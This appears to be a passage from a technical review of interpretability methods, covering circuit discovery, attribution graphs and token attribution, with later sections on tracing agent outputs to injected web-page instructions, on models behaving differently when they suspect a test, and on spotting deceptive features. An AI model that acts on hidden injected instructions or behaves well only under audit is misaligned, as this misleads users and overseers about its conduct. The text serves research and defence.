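Patching requires someone to write the corrupted sentence. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid this by building circuits from ALTI's measure of how close each contribution is to the whole. They start from the final vector at "cabinet" and keep every incoming edge whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 4%. They repeat this for each vector those edges came from until they reach the input. On the task with Mary and John, this took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for the patching method ACDC.

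Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile. In one task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a valid end year. The original patching study changed the start year to one ending in "01". In Ferrando and Voita's analysis, the same heads were important for "01" as for other years, since the model still has to pick a later year, but those heads were less important for "00".

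This seems to be a problem only for researchers who don't state their contrast. Replacing "keys" with "key" tests for number, and replacing it with "cats" would test for topic, so the circuits should differ. Without a contrast, the routes include heads that matter for nearly every text, such as heads that attend to the previous token. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both methods to compare languages and found that information flow routes tend to give larger and more generic circuits.

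### The circuit benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four tasks and four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They calculated $f$ for circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, where $k$ is the fraction of edges kept, and combined the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

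A circuit can score above 1 on $f$ by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer. If $f$ were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, which is better than a perfect copy of the model would score, but CMD would be 0.5, which is worse than the ideal of 0. CMD seems the better measure for safety, because a component that suppresses a behaviour is also part of the explanation. The table gives some of the CMD results (lower is better).

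| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen 0.5B | Mary and John, Llama 8B | Simple multiple choice, Llama 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

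EAP-IG was best on average, though plain EAP did better on both sets of questions shown here. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. Another may be that patching tests one edge at a time, so like blank-out it can miss edges that can substitute for each other.

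Information flow routes did worse than random edges in 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task. However, the benchmark favours EAP and EAP-IG, because it corrupts the edges outside the circuit with the same kind of contrasting inputs that these methods use to choose edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used this benchmark. Mohebbi and Sarti were among the organizers. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and reached some of the lowest CMD scores. Another team combined four methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task from 1.85 to 2.43. Since the model's own behaviour corresponds to a CPR of 1, this made the circuits better at the task but not more like the model.

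Later work has found similar problems. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for interactions between components. Another method, MAttr, got a higher CPR, mostly by overshooting, but its values of 1 − CMD added up to only 1.0 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 9.1 for the paper's method.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. In 24.4% of EAP-IG pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, performed worse on new examples. When the test replaced activations with averages instead of values from other inputs, the figure rose to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

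The choice of replacement also mattered in *CircuitKIT*. EAP, EAP-IG and a third variant all recovered GPT-2's choice between the names perfectly in a patching test, but they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when the test zeroed everything outside the circuit. CD-T found none of the known heads there, because 12 of the 15 components it selected were feed-forward networks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose circuits were more consistent than EAP-IG's but not always more faithful.

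### Attribution graphs

Even a faithful circuit can be hard to interpret, because one head or feed-forward network does many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses smaller units called features. The researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, called a cross-layer transcoder, which consists of millions of features. Only about a hundred of them are active at each token in the smaller of the two models studied. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them.

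Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. On a test set that excluded easy cases, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes" and fix the attention weights and normalization at their values from the original model. The outputs match the original model's exactly only because of these corrections.

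An attribution graph links the input tokens, active features, error nodes and output. The weight of a link is the activation of its source times a fixed connection strength, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming link weights. For "The keys to the cabinet", a "plural noun" feature at "keys" might have an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5 to an "expect a plural verb" feature at "cabinet", so the link contributes 3. If the only other input is 1 from an error node, the graph leaves a quarter of the second feature's input unexplained.

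The method finds the important nodes by adding up the paths through the graph, as CAGE does for tokens. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence from the input that reaches the output without passing through an error node. On one example prompt it was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for transcoders that each cover a single layer. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

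An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which may work differently. To test the graph's predictions, the researchers suppressed one feature in the original model and measured the effect on another. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predictions. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

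The most obvious failures of circuit analysis came from holding the attention weights fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph links this output to the earlier "Sally", which is about what token attribution would show, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. If the query and the key are each a sum of features, their match is a sum over pairs of features:

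$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} (\text{feature } a \text{ at } i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, (\text{feature } b \text{ at } j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the example, the heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed these features from the keys at "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question, heads attended to the right option because it had "correct answer" features. Changing which option had these features changed the model's answer.

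This explains the match with one position, but the attention weight also depends on the matches with all the others. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find which of those other positions matter. They also had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the links through feed-forward networks are no longer linear. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few readable parts.

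### Open tools and their cost

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna, of the EAP-IG paper, developed it with Mateusz Piotrowski. Users can generate graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2b, view them on the website Neuronpedia, and change features to test a hypothesis. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library to study whether models plan ahead. The graphs in that study still held attention fixed, so they left out any effect a feature has by redirecting attention.

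The transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and each graph requires attribution for every active feature at every token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) therefore describes 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation. Its new transcoder had a replacement score 0.04 higher than a similar design. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether the training is always necessary. Graphs built from the model's own neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one family of transcoders, but not another. The researchers also used neurons to find features for apology and distress in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

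According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), finding circuits is increasingly automatic, but explaining what they do still largely requires human analysis.

### Tracing an output to injected text

Token attribution already has a practical use in security. ContextCite can trace an answer to malicious instructions in a document, and TracLLM and AttnTrace do similar work on long inputs. TracLLM searches for the passages that contributed most and reduces the noise in their scores, while AttnTrace averages attention over random subsets of the text.

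Agents make this harder. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, includes the instruction in its notes, and acts on the notes several steps later. Attribution of the action may lead only to the notes. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, deal with this by repeating the attribution:

1. Score all earlier turns of the conversation with any attribution method, and keep up to three.
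2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If the model wrote it, attribute that turn in the same way.
4. If it is the result of a tool, such as a database search, go to the turn in which the model called the tool, and continue from there.

Tokengeist extends what CAGE does for a chain of reasoning to whole conversations. In one example, an airline's agent promised that travel insurance would give a full refund. A single attribution picked out the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traced the claim to the user's health reason for cancelling and to the user ID the agent had used to look up the booking.

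Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in two existing collections. They used some of the claims to choose Tokengeist's settings and tested it on the other 3,592. In the larger collection, Tokengeist raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average with the two best base methods. It attributes each turn at most once, so an average conversation in that collection, which has 27 turns, needs at most 27 attributions.

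These figures measure agreement with reference graphs that language models produced and people partly checked, so they don't establish influence. GPT-4.1 also wrote the conversations in the larger collection, while smaller open models supplied the attention weights, so the scores describe how one model processes another's transcript. When the open models rewrote the turns themselves, repeated attribution still matched the reference graphs better than a single pass did.

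The benchmark has no category for injected instructions, so the test provides little evidence about them. Tokengeist also treats only user and system messages as original sources. An instruction hidden in a tool's result would therefore appear in the graph as an intermediate step, and an investigator who looked only at the end points would miss it.

### Two arguments about safety

The case for using token attribution as a safety tool has four premises:

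1. Some harmful outputs happen because of particular text in the input.
2. Attribution can reduce a long input to a few suspect passages at modest cost.
3. Removing those passages and running the model again shows whether they mattered.
4. The operator can then block the source or filter out similar text.

The third premise makes the argument fairly robust, because a wrong attribution only means doing another run. But it protects better against false alarms than against misses. If two web pages contain the same instruction, an operator who removes them one at a time could wrongly clear both.

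Token attribution can miss a bias that a model learned in training. Suppose training has left a shopping assistant with a tendency to favour one company's laptops. When a user asks for advice, it names that company, and attribution highlights "laptop" and "recommend". Those words did affect the output, but they would also affect the output of an assistant without this tendency. Scores that always add up to 1 are especially misleading, because some word has to receive the credit even when the preference came from training.

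Comparing token attributions across many prompts might reveal what a single prompt can't. If an agent behaves well only when its instructions contain words that suggest a test, the comparison could identify those words. That would be valuable evidence of when the behaviour changes, but not of what the agent is trying to achieve. A model could also infer from the whole situation that it is being tested, with no single word making much difference.

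The corresponding argument for circuits is as follows:

1. A goal or plan can affect an output only through the model's activations.
2. Circuit analysis can identify some of those activations and describe them in terms people understand.
3. Changing them shows whether they influence the output.
4. What researchers find on the prompts they study also holds for other prompts.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is weaker, and Ameisen and colleagues give several cases against it. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they may miss the cause when a model gives a false answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. Feature labels can also be wrong, even in arithmetic.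 The researchers thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, but it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expect finer distinctions, such as between kinds of refusal, to be much harder to label correctly.

The fourth premise needs evidence in each case, because an attribution graph describes one prompt, and circuits for whole tasks don't always transfer. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP found a circuit on sentences about two people. The circuit hardly worked even on such sentences, with a faithfulness score of 0.07, and it scored −0.62 on sentences about three people.

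Researchers probably don't need a complete explanation of a model's computation to show that it is being deceptive. If they find a feature for deceiving the user, and suppressing it makes the model honest, the parts of the graph they can't explain hardly weaken that finding. But a graph with no sign of deception doesn't show that there was none, because it could have been in the error nodes.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes circuits more directly useful for safety questions. It builds the attribution graph for the score of a probe for some concept, instead of for an output token. If a probe for deception fired, researchers could use the graph to trace which features triggered it, even if the model had not yet written anything false.

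### System cards and outside access

Developers have started to use evidence from inside a model in system cards, the reports they publish with new releases. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it experimented with for the alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company used gradient attribution to pick out the internal features that mattered to a behaviour, including features for "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Methods from the same family are used to score words.

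The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses internal evidence on a larger scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that the readouts connected this to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

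cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is important, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes the audit too reassuring, while one that merely notices the test may not. Suppressing the relevant features and repeating the audit would help to distinguish the two.

Outsiders can't run that experiment on a closed model unless the developer gives them access to its activations. Gradients, patching and attribution graphs require the same access, and the open tracing library works only with models whose weights are available. An assessor using an ordinary interface can still delete a suspect passage and compare the outputs. An assessor can also run the transcript through an open model and trace that model, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1's conversations, but this shows how the open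 model processes the transcript and gives only indirect evidence about the closed one.
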